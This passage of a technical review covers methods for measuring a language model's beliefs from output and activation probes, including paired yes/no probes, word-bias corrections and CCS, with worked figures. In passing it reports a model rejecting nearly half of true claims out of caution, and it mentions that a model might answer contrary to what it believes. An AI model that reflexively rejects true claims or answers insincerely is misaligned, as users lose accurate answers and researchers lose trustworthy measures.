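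The less stable claims moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. But the differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for definitions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. These results support the direction of the effect fairly well, but its size in any particular model is uncertain. Movement also includes increases in probability, so a claim can move a lot without becoming less probable according to the model.

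Most of the statements x used in the stability score have no bearing on P. Learning that Surat is in India should not change anyone's mind about Oslo, so when "Given x, P" falls below the threshold, the most likely cause is that an irrelevant sentence has disturbed the probe's reading. Kim and Kang found a similar sensitivity in token probabilities, which changed greatly with the preceding text even though the answer stayed the same. Because the score gives every x equal weight, the few that do bear on P, like "Oslo is in Sweden", have little influence on it. A version limited to relevant statements would be a better test of whether beliefs fit together.

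Resistance isn't always a good sign either. Dies and colleagues point out that a wrong judgement would be very stable if it survived all counterevidence. Someone who hears several peers agree on a different answer has some reason to reconsider, even if the peers are wrong, and changing their mind doesn't prove that they had no belief before.

### The same question in different surroundings

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) interfere more gently, leaving the question unchanged and putting a harmless sentence on the same topic before it. For example, they tell the model that artists can release an EP at any point in their careers, then ask which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The added sentence gives no hint of the answer. As a check, they compared accuracy on a set of statistics questions with and without such sentences, and found no consistent change across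 26 models.

They collect 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with various added sentences. The measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is

C3 = 1 − distance between the two sets of answers

where the distance runs from 0, for sets with the same mix of answers, to 1. The researchers then tested how well C3 predicts correct answers, compared with self-consistency and with agreement across paraphrases. The table gives averages over 16 models. The calibration error is the one defined earlier, and lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and higher is better.

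| Question set | Calibration error: C3 | Calibration error: paraphrasing | Calibration error: self-consistency | AUROC: C3 | AUROC: paraphrasing | AUROC: self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.189 | 0.271 | 0.224 | 0.722 | 0.634 | 0.643 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.072 | 0.157 | 0.142 | 0.917 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.338 | 0.406 | 0.382 | 0.597 | 0.547 | 0.577 |
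| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.160 | 0.249 | 0.225 | 0.873 | 0.828 | 0.858 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.110 | 0.165 | 0.131 | 0.847 | 0.778 | 0.812 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.166 | 0.411 | 0.393 | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.792 |

C3 did best in every row on both metrics. Two further metrics, AUPRC-P and AUPRC-N, measure how well high scores pick out right answers and low scores pick out wrong ones, respectively. C3 also came first on these, except for AUPRC-N on FActScore, where it scored 0.701, against 0.716 for paraphrasing and 0.731 for self-consistency.

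The biggest gain was on SimpleQA, where models often repeat the same wrong answer. The added sentences seem to make models change some of these answers. On the statistics questions, C3 ranked answers only slightly better than chance, and for some models it did worse than self-consistency.

Paraphrasing came last of the three in every row, behind repeating the question word for word. Wu and colleagues suggest that a language model can change a question's meaning when it paraphrases it, so some of the disagreement between answers is unrelated to the model's knowledge. This counts against paraphrase tests of that kind, but not necessarily against LoID. The paraphrasing baseline compares the answers a model writes, whereas LoID compares the probabilities of two fixed words across a fixed set of templates. A model could write the same answer to every paraphrase while its log-odds scores varied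 considerably.

C3 also gives only partial support to the coherence view, since it doesn't involve a related question. It supports the narrower idea that an answer deserves more trust if it stays the same when the surrounding text changes. It also has a flaw similar to that of the paraphrase spread, which is small when a model is evenly split on every template. If a model guessed each of the same five EPs equally often, with and without the extra sentence, the two sets of answers would match and C3 would by definition be at its maximum.

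### How defenders of paraphrase tests can reply

Paraphrases have an advantage over other related questions because they require no further knowledge. A model may hold the original belief firmly and still fail a related question because it lacks the additional knowledge that question requires.

The viper example shows how. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that vipers are vertebrates but doesn't know much anatomy. It gives a probability of 0.5 that a viper has a brain if it is a vertebrate, and 0.2 if it isn't. Its overall credence that vipers have brains should then be

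0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.485

A model may strongly believe that vipers are vertebrates but not know that vertebrates have brains. If it has to answer true or false, it will say that vipers are vertebrates but don't have brains. It then fails both the entailment test and the contrapositive test because it lacks that fact, even though its credences are perfectly coherent.

Some of the evidence from Xu and colleagues fits this reply. They had a language model rate the popularity of their facts on a scale from 1 to 10. The median was about 7 for facts with high neighbour scores and about 4 for those with low scores, and the low-scoring facts were also harder. Obscurity may explain both why models abandoned the low-scoring facts and why they answered the neighbouring questions poorly. Comparing facts of equal popularity would help separate the two explanations.

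A related question can also be flawed. One model always named Queen Emma as co-founder of the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii, but answered no to "Is Emma remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii?" The researchers conclude that the model failed to connect Emma with the hospital. But the question omitted the word "Queen", so the model may instead have failed to identify which Emma they meant.

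The reply is much weaker when the related question needs no new facts. A model that believes a claim should reject its negation, and a model that scores 1.42 for hypertension and the risk of stroke should have a clearly negative score for hypertension and the chance of avoiding a stroke. When the related question does depend on another fact, researchers can ask about that fact separately. If a model accepts that vipers are vertebrates and that all vertebrates have brains, but denies that vipers have brains, ignorance of anatomy can't explain the denial. Hase and colleagues tested only the first and last of these three statements, so their 16.5% reflects both missing knowledge and real inconsistency.

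## The view that output probabilities are not enough to establish a belief

Paraphrases and related questions can show whether a model's answers are consistent, but not whether the probability of a word measures belief in a claim. A language model learns to predict text, so the probability it gives to "positive" is primarily an estimate of how likely that word is to come next. Sceptics doubt that researchers can infer a credence from this estimate using outputs alone.

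### Assent as a share of assent and dissent

The most careful attempt to do so comes from Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?* They begin by asking the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim, and treating the probability of "yes" as its credence in p. They then correct two faults. A model might agree by writing "sure" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of every way of assenting. It might also write that it can't discuss the matter, and the probability of such replies lowers the total for assent without expressing any doubt about p. They therefore compare assent only with dissent:

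credence in p = probability of assent / (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

They suggest that "yes" and "no" alone may be close enough in practice. This is the same calculation as LoID's rescaling, with different words.

The formula applies to any claim, and it doesn't assume that the model is coherent. The model's credences in p and not-p come from separate questions, so they can add up to more or less than 1. Hofweber and colleagues argue that they should add up to 1 in a model trained to be truthful. They cite the philosopher James Joyce, who proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are. For example, credences of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in not-p have a total squared error of 0.34 if p is true and 0.74 if p is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 have lower errors, 0.32 and 0.72.

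The weak point is the probability that the formula leaves out. These two cases have the same share:

| Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Everything else | Share of assent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.996 | 0.75 |

In the top row, the model outputs "yes" or "no" 80% of the time. In the bottom row it almost never outputs either, so a small change in probability can change the share a lot. Moving 0.002 of probability from "yes" to "no" would lower the share from 0.75 to 0.25 in the bottom row, but leave it at about 0.75 in the top row.

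The bottom row's meaning depends on where the other 0.996 of the probability goes. If it goes to a refusal, leaving it out is reasonable, because a refusal needn't reflect any view about p. But if it goes to "unlikely", the model nearly always expresses doubt about a claim in which it supposedly has a credence of 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies so they can measure credence separately and then check whether the hedges match it. That is a sensible aim, but here the measurement would rest on 0.4% of the output probability.

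They also describe two limits of the formula. It measures "revealed belief", so it fails for a model that answers contrary to what it believes. It also gives the strength of a belief only if the model has beliefs. On their account, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Training on text alone doesn't create such states, because a false representation that improves predictions is not defective. Training that rewards truthful answers might create them. By this standard, GPT-2, one of the models in the LoID experiments, has no beliefs for log-odds scores to measure.

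### Whether the method detects credences that exist

Keeling and Street (2024) reject the same formula in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, as part of a wider argument with three claims.

The first claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally. Many say they want models to report their own uncertainty honestly, which presupposes that the models have some uncertainty to report. If they only wanted useful numbers, any well-calibrated output would do. The second claim is that models may well have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive. Internal probes can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so activations carry information about truth, but this information need not be a degree of confidence in each claim. The third claim is that even if models have credences, current methods may not detect them.

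Output probabilities are hard to treat as credences because they apply to words, while credences apply to claims. Keeling and Street accept that a researcher can ignore a word like "triangle", which expresses no attitude to the question. But "probably" and "unsure" do express one, so the reason for counting "yes" also applies to them. The researcher would then have to combine the probability of each word with the confidence it conveys, and there is no obvious way to do this if, for example, a model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably".

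A second problem is that output probabilities depend on wording. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, and choosing either as the true measure would be arbitrary. Averaging over paraphrases, as LoID does, is a natural solution. Keeling and Street consider a similar solution and reply that it would need its own argument for why the result should reflect a credence. LoID's choice of ten templates was empirical, so it doesn't provide that argument.

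Keeling and Street's discussion of temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more or less predictable, also applies to paired probes. The software divides every raw score by the temperature before computing probabilities, which divides the log-odds score by the same number. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1 and doubles both the belief strength and the paraphrase spread, although nothing in the model has changed. Keeling and Street reasonably suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1.

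### Four conditions on a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think researchers should look inside the model instead. Economists can measure a person's credences by paying for accurate forecasts, but a language model has no evident use for money. However, researchers can read and alter a model's activations, which is harder to do with a person's brain.

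They also reject the idea that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for true beliefs, yet humans track the truth in some domains because it helps them reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth as a means of predicting text. Whether it does is an empirical question, and they propose four conditions for answering it, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

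| Condition | What the internal representation must do | What a paired output probe can test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be mostly right about things the model should know | Accuracy of the outputs, on claims with settled answers |
| Coherence | Agree across paraphrases, negations and combinations of claims | Coherence of the outputs, if the researcher adds negations and combinations |
| Uniformity | Work the same way across subjects | Only whether one pair of words works across subjects |
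| Use | Help determine what the model writes | Nothing, because this requires changing the activations |

LoID's spread covers only the paraphrase part of coherence. To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher could find the activations that represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, change them so that they represent it as false, and ask the model what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using the representation.

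Accuracy alone is too weak a test because other properties, such as being true and easy to check online, coincide with truth in any practical set of examples. In earlier experiments for *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann trained internal probes on true and false statements about animals, cities and other subjects. The probes classified 81% to 83% of new scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of their negations, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the scientific negations was still only 53% to 60%. The probes had apparently learned a property that coincided with truth in simple sentences but not in sentences containing "not".

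### Training a classifier on opposing pairs

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, was an influential attempt to find truth in activations without labelled examples. Like a paired output probe, it uses a statement and its negation, often created by writing "Yes" or "No" after the same sentence. The researcher records the model's activations for each version, then trains a classifier to turn them into two probabilities that add up to 1.

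Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For one pair it is

loss = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

where p₊ is the probability for the statement and p₋ the probability for its negation. Training minimizes the average over all pairs. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the classifier could satisfy this by answering 0.5 every time.

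| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

LoID's two shares add up to 1 by construction, so their sum is not evidence of coherence. CCS faces a real constraint because it has to find a pattern in the activations that separates many statements from their negations.

But truth isn't the only property that can give a low CCS loss. For example, many people wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A classifier that detects truth might give this statement 0.1 and its negation 0.9, while one that detects popular opinion might give them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have a loss of 0.01. Schouten and colleagues report that Farquhar and colleagues proved a more general result in 2023: for any CCS classifier, there is an arbitrary classifier with the same loss. Farquhar and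 colleagues also found in experiments that methods of this kind failed to find knowledge when truth wasn't the most prominent difference between the examples.

Misconceptions cause problems for probes in practice. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested internal probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. In the four models for which it compared methods, CCS had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.85, while probes trained on labelled answers had 0.80 to 0.94. Labels help a probe find the right property, but they also give it information that CCS does not receive.

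### Reversing the claim as well as the answer

A stricter version of CCS reverses the claim as well as the "Yes" or "No" that follows it. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) paired harmful statements with safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In other pairs, one statement was the direct negation of the other. They added "Yes" and "No" separately to each statement, which gives four probabilities per pair. If S is the safe statement and H the harmful one, a consistent classifier should treat "S. Yes" like "H. No", and "S. No" like "H. Yes".

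They measure this in two ways. Polar consistency is

½ × [(S yes − H no)² + (S no − H yes)²] × sign(S yes − H yes) × sign(H no − S no)

where each sign is +1 or −1. (The printed formula has an error in the last term, but this version reproduces the paper's examples.) The squared differences are small when the probabilities match as they should, and the result is negative when the classifier favours S with one ending and H with the other. The contradiction index is

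S yes × H yes + S no × H no

and it is high when the classifier accepts both statements or rejects both. The paper illustrates the two metrics with simulated probabilities:

| Pattern | S yes | H no | S no | H yes | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
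| Inverted | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.84 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear preference | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The top two rows get almost the same scores although they favour opposite statements, so the metrics measure consistency, not correctness. The bottom row has the lowest contradiction index because most of its probabilities are low. The two metrics therefore need to be read together, along with a separate measure of how accurately the classifier tells safe statements from harmful ones.

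The researchers tested 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, classifiers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers (the successive stages of a model's computation). In smaller models, they reached that accuracy in 1.6% of the layers. Versions trained to follow instructions were more accurate and had lower contradiction scores.

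As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed average polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322, while the differences between negated and reworded pairs were only 0.030 and 0.073. This is good evidence that the classifiers respond to negation and not just to an extra word. It doesn't show that they detect what the model takes to be true, because a classifier that detects offensiveness, or what people generally approve of, could also separate these statements.

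### When activations and yes-or-no answers disagree

The strongest evidence against relying on outputs comes from cases where an internal probe finds the right answer and the output doesn't. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used questions whose text contradicts common sense, such as a description of a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Their output test compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which makes it a paired probe. They also trained an internal probe on questions that agree with common sense and applied it to 80 that don't. In models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the internal probe found the answer that the text supported at least 97% of the time, while the yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

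They then repeated the comparison with five templates on one model, Qwen2.5 7B, training a separate internal probe for each template:

| Template | Internal probe accuracy | Yes-or-no accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 63% |
| Short | 100% | 56% |
| Passive | 98% | 53% |
| Chinese | 98% | 71% |
| Indirect | 98% | 62% |

A paired output probe would do poorly on all of these templates, and averaging its results across them wouldn't recover the answer that the internal probes find. But when Ding and Zhang applied an internal probe trained on one template to the other four, accuracy averaged only 67%, and in 5 of the 20 combinations it was no better than chance. The internal probes therefore fall short on uniformity and on the paraphrase part of coherence. Wording is still a problem for internal probes, because the researcher has to know which template the probe fits.

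Other results in the paper make the gap look less like hidden knowledge. Each question was paired with one that swapped cause and effect, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the right answer partly coincided with the question's format, so the probe may have been detecting the format. They built a stricter set of questions to separate direct causes from correlations and common causes. There was no gap on that set, where both the internal probe and Qwen2.5 14B's yes-or-no answers were right every time.

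The form of the question also mattered a great deal. On the questions that contradict common sense, the 7B model gave the supported answer 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 99% of the time when it had to choose between two labelled arrows, one for each direction of cause. A test that relies on a single pair of words can therefore miss information that appears in the output when the question is asked differently. A better output test might have done as well as the internal probe.

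Cho and colleagues found that the advantage of internal probes depends on the subject. On TruthfulQA, measures based on outputs reached an AUROC of at most 0.64 across the four models. On three more ordinary question sets, the probability Qwen2 7B assigned to an answer being true had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as an internal measure (0.91 to 0.97). Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did little better than chance on the ordinary sets, at 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several sets raised their AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the models with at least a billion parameters.

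### The effect of surrounding text

Kim and Kang showed experimentally that token probabilities shift with the text before an answer. Schouten and colleagues found a similar weakness in internal probes when they tested four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on statements that followed a related premise. In one example, the premise describes a picture as "Four children are playing in some water", and the statement is that the children are wet.

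A supporting premise should raise the probability of the statement, and an irrelevant or garbled one should not change it. The researchers calculate an error by dividing the change after an irrelevant or garbled premise by the change after the supporting one. Suppose a probe gives the statement a probability of 0.50 by itself, 0.80 after the supporting premise and 0.62 after a string of random characters. The error is 0.12 / 0.30, or 0.4, so the random characters have 40% of the effect of the supporting premise. The probes they tested generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant or garbled text often affected them too.

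One would expect a belief to be somewhat sensitive to context, but it isn't always clear how sensitive it should be. For example, a prompt can state that "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is incorrect, and then ask when New York has its shortest days. A model might accept the prompt for the sake of the question or rely on what it learned in training. The two policies call for different probabilities, so the researchers scored them separately. A single number from an internal or external probe doesn't show which policy the model followed.

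### What outputs have in their favour

Defenders of output probabilities can reply that an internal probe may detect information that the model encodes but never uses. A classifier trained on activations learns to use any information that helps it sort the examples, whether or not the model's later computations use it. An output probability is part of the model's behaviour because it determines how often the model writes a given word. The behaviourist view of credence, common in economics, relies only on an agent's choices and does not require a hidden quantity behind them.

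Experiments that change activations partly answer this. Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2 7B's activations along the direction their probe had learned, first one way and then the other. The error rate on TruthfulQA moved from 61% to 52%, while random directions had almost no effect. So the model uses this direction to some extent, although most of its errors remained. Ding and Zhang found that removing their direction from a 7B model's activations eliminated 96% of the difference between its predictions for paired questions, but moving the activations along the direction changed yes-or-no accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

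A probe trained on correct answers may measure something other than belief, even when the model uses the information the probe detects. Cho and colleagues point out that if a model confidently asserts a misconception, its output reflects what it believes, not whether the belief is correct. A probe that flags the error is useful for catching mistakes, but the confident wrong answer may be a better guide to what the model believes. People can also hold a false belief while having information that should have corrected it.

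The argument from behaviour is strongest when the model is likely to write one of the two words. If their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, the preference for "yes" shapes most of the model's replies. If they are 0.003 and 0.001, the model would write one of the words only about four times in a thousand, so the preference has almost no effect on its behaviour. Defenders of paired probes can therefore cite behaviour as support only if they also report how probable the two words are.

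## Does the comparison measure the claim or the words?

Even a model that often writes "positive" or "negative" may prefer one of them for reasons unrelated to the claim, and the neutral grammar of LoID's templates doesn't rule this out. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues also tested different names for the features, such as "hypertension" or "presenting with hypertension" instead of "having hypertension". But every version kept the same outcome and the same two answer words, so a general preference for "positive" could have affected them all.

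### How a word can win without a belief

One possible cause is word frequency, which Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, list among the surface features that affect log-probabilities. Suppose "positive" is three times as common as "negative" at the end of sentences like the probe. A model that knew nothing about hypertension might then give odds of 3 to 1 for "positive", which is a log-odds score of 1.10. Stock phrases such as "positive correlation" and "negative impact" can have a similar effect, so "correlation" and "impact" may shift the score in opposite directions whatever the sentence is about.

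Models also learn from what people choose to write, which is only part of what people believe. Hardly anyone writes that lions don't live in the ocean, because everyone knows it. In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects models, using 4,000 everyday claims, half of them false. They gave models keywords such as "lion, located at, ocean" and asked for a correct sentence. Separately, they asked yes-or-no questions such as "do lions live in the ocean?"

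With two worked examples in the prompt, one version of InstructGPT answered "no" to 86.1% of the questions about false claims. When asked to write a sentence from the keywords of a false claim, it included the necessary negation only 48.7% of the time, and otherwise tended to write sentences like "Lions live in the ocean". The researchers attribute this to the rarity of negative statements in training text and other statistical shortcuts. ChatGPT, the newest model tested, had a much smaller gap (85.7% and 78.4%, with ten examples). These models are now old, but a paired probe is also a sentence-completion task, so the same shortcuts could affect it.

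### Answering "yes" to both sides

Another problem for tests that use "yes" and "no" is acquiescence, the psychologists' term for people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this tendency, mostly with questions about legal texts. Two of the question forms were "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

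Braun concluded that in English the models leaned towards the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Braun based this on finding that "no" answers usually outnumbered choices of the second option when the question was neutral ("Valid" or "Void"). But "no" to "Do you disagree?" corresponds to the first option, so the comparison doesn't work for that form. A better check is to add up the "yes" answers across both forms. A consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one of the two forms of each question, so the 3,394 English questions should produce 3,394 "yes" answers.

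| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 4,283 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 4,076 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 4,346 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 4,414 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 3,335 |

Four of the five models, including the Gemma model that LoID relies on, answered "yes" 20% to 30% too often. The counts therefore look more like a tendency to affirm than a tendency to write "no", although a model that sometimes treated "disagree" as "agree" would produce the same excess.

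Other models lean towards "no". In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies* (2026), Catalán Gris and Gerdes tested GPT-5.2 on 235 true claims from articles on syntax and a false counterpart for each. For example, they made the true claim "In Warlpiri, all intransitive verbs combine with an absolutive subject" false by replacing "absolutive" with "ergative". GPT-5.2 rejected 92% of the false claims, but also 48% of the true ones. Catalán Gris and Gerdes attribute this more to caution than to ignorance. Researchers therefore have to measure which way a model leans rather than assume it.

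### Two meanings of "positive"

"The impact of hypertension on risk of stroke is positive" can mean that hypertension raises the risk or that its effect is good. A model that firmly believes hypertension causes strokes should complete the sentence with "positive" under the first reading and "negative" under the second.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model would choose the right word 95% of the time if the meaning were clear, and takes "positive" to mean "upward" with probability r. The share that goes to "positive" is then

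r × 0.95 + (1 − r) × 0.05

If r is 0.8, the share is 0.77 and the log-odds score is 1.21. The score is 0 if r is 0.5 and −1.21 if r is 0.2. The belief is the same in all three cases, but a reader could conclude from the score that hypertension causes strokes, prevents them or has no effect.

The problem mainly affects bad outcomes, such as illness, crime and unpaid debts. The impact of more education on income is "positive" in both senses, because income rises and that is good. For bad outcomes, researchers could use a sentence that ends in "higher" or "lower", such as "Compared with other people, people with hypertension have a risk of stroke that is". These words don't express approval, but one of them may still be more common than the other.

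### Reversing the claim

A researcher can estimate the word bias by reversing the claim and leaving the answer words alone. Suppose the log-odds score is the sum of two parts, where b reflects the model's view of the claim and a is its general preference for "positive". The sentence about the risk of stroke then has a score of a + b. If the sentence ends with "chance of avoiding a stroke is" instead, the same belief favours "negative", so the score is a − b. Adding and subtracting the two scores gives

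b = (score for the claim − score for its reversal) / 2

a = (score for the claim + score for its reversal) / 2

The invented score for hypertension in the earlier example was 1.42. If the reversed sentence scores 0.78, then b is 0.32 and a, the preference for the word, is 1.10, which is more than three quarters of the apparent belief. Correcting for this preference lowers the odds from 4.1 to 1 to 1.4 to 1, and the share for "positive" from 81% to 58%.

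The bias may vary between templates, so it is best to correct each template separately. The average of the b values then replaces the belief strength, and their standard deviation replaces the paraphrase spread.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used the same arithmetic on personality questionnaires in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Agreeing with "I worry about things" indicates higher neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates lower neuroticism. If ratings are measured from the midpoint of the scale, half the difference between a model's average ratings for the two kinds of item gives the trait, and half the sum gives the bias towards high or low ratings.

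Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between 56 models, depending on the trait, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between about 21,000 people. Agreement with the direct items correlated negatively with agreement with the reversed items in people (−0.69 to −0.82), but positively in models (0.61 to 0.81). Five models gave every item the same rating. Bias was only weakly related to size among the open models, although the ten proprietary models had less of it.

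These percentages don't carry over directly to factual claims. Language models may differ little in personality, in which case bias would explain most of the variation in their answers. They have, however, learned a great deal about strokes. The result still shows that a model's answers can be very regular without reflecting what the questions are about.

Reversing the outcome also makes the two meanings of "positive" agree. Hypertension lowers the chance of avoiding a stroke, which is bad, so "negative" now fits in both senses. The table continues the earlier calculation for a model with a firm belief, assuming no other word bias.

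| Chance that "positive" means "upward" | Score, risk of stroke | Score, chance of avoiding a stroke | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.94 | −2.94 | 2.94 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.21 | −2.94 | 2.08 | −0.87 |
| 50% | 0 | −2.94 | 1.47 | −1.47 |
| 20% | −1.21 | −2.94 | 0.87 | −2.08 |

The correction understates the belief in the lower three rows, but b has the right sign in all of them. The correction works only if the researcher reverses the outcome. Changing the feature to "not having hypertension" reverses both meanings, so b in the bottom row would be −1.21, which has the wrong sign.

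### When the reversal goes wrong

The correction assumes that the word bias is the same in both sentences. If it isn't, the estimate of b is off by half the difference between the two biases. "Avoiding a stroke" describes something good, which may itself make "positive" more likely. If this raises the bias by 1.00 in the reversed sentence, the true b in the hypertension example is 0.82 rather than the estimated 0.32. If the bias is instead 0.64 lower in the reversed sentence, the true b is zero.

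The correction also assumes that the model understands the reversal. A model that ignored the word "avoiding" would score 1.42 on both sentences, and the formula would give b = 0 however firm its belief was. Older models made such errors. *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3 answered "True" both to "One is a number that comes before zero" and to the same sentence with "after" in place of "before".

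Hénot-Mortier studied opposites more systematically in *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* (2024), using 107 pairs of adjectives. "Not tall" usually suggests "short", but "not short" doesn't suggest "tall" as strongly. "He is not tall. She too is short" should therefore sound more natural than "He is not short. She too is tall." Three of the four models tested, all from 2018 or 2019, assigned higher probability to the more natural kind of sentence. But word frequency may explain part of the difference, and the models didn't reliably treat "not" as reversing an adjective's meaning. Reversing a statement with "not" can therefore introduce its own asymmetry.

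GPT-5.2 seems to handle negation much better. It rejected 89% of false claims made by inserting a simple negation, compared with 92% of those that stated an incompatible alternative. Even so, researchers should try several ways of reversing a claim and include claims that the model certainly knows to be true or false. If the scores for those claims reverse as they should and the score for hypertension doesn't, a weak belief is the more likely explanation.

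### Two other corrections

Researchers can also estimate word bias from a sentence with no content. *RBCorr* (2026) describes an existing method that replaces the content with "N/A", a mask marker or an empty string. The researcher averages the probability of each answer word over these blank inputs, then divides the word's probability in the real sentence by this average. For log-odds scores this becomes a subtraction, as in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026):

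corrected score = score − log(average P+ for blanks / average P− for blanks)

Suppose "The impact of N/A on N/A is" and similar blank sentences give average probabilities of 0.15 for "positive" and 0.06 for "negative". The log of their ratio, 0.92, is the baseline, and subtracting it lowers the hypertension score from 1.42 to 0.50. This correction doesn't require the model to understand a reversal. But it assumes that the word bias is the same in a blank sentence as in a real one, and a blank sentence lacks the associations of "risk" or "stroke". Removing only the feature and keeping the outcome would preserve some of those associations.

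Some word pairs also need a correction for length, because multiplying token probabilities penalizes words with several tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities before applying the content-free correction. For example, a word whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 has a total probability of 0.18 but a geometric mean of 0.42. It ranks below a one-token word with probability 0.25 before the adjustment and above it afterwards. The adjustment can overcorrect, because the end of a word is often easy to predict from its beginning. "Positive" and "negative" were single tokens in LoID's models, so they needed no length correction.

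Jung and colleagues compare a statement with its negation using only the probability of "True":

belief = (P(True | statement) − P(True | negation)) / (P(True | statement) + P(True | negation))

The result runs from −1 to 1. If "True" has a probability of 0.8 after the statement and 0.2 after the negation, the result is 0.6. If both probabilities are 0.8, it is zero. Any factor that multiplies both probabilities cancels out. The formula equals the hyperbolic tangent of half the difference between the two log-probabilities of "True", so it is closely related to the reversal correction.

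The formula and the reversal correction can still disagree sharply when "True" is very likely in both cases. Suppose the probability of "True" is 0.99 after the statement and 0.90 after the negation, and "False" gets the rest. The formula gives a belief of only 0.05. The log-odds scores are 4.60 and 2.20, so the reversal correction gives b = 1.20, or odds of 3.3 to 1. The formula suits a bias that multiplies the probability of "True", while the reversal correction suits one that adds a constant to the log-odds. A researcher who doesn't know how the bias works can't tell which answer is better.

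Jung and colleagues add a useful safeguard, which they call logical integrity. They trust a statement's score only if the model's preferred answer changes when the statement is negated. The example above fails this test, and so does the hypertension example, where the model prefers "positive" in both sentences. A researcher applying this rule would report no reliable belief instead of a belief of 0.32.

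### What comparing sentences can reveal

Despite these problems, probability comparisons detect knowledge. Kauf and colleagues tested three models with 7 billion parameters, each with and without instruction training, on pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The models assigned the plausible sentence a higher probability in 91% to 93% of the pairs. On harder pairs, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", their accuracy fell to between 71% and 82%, while people reached 95%.

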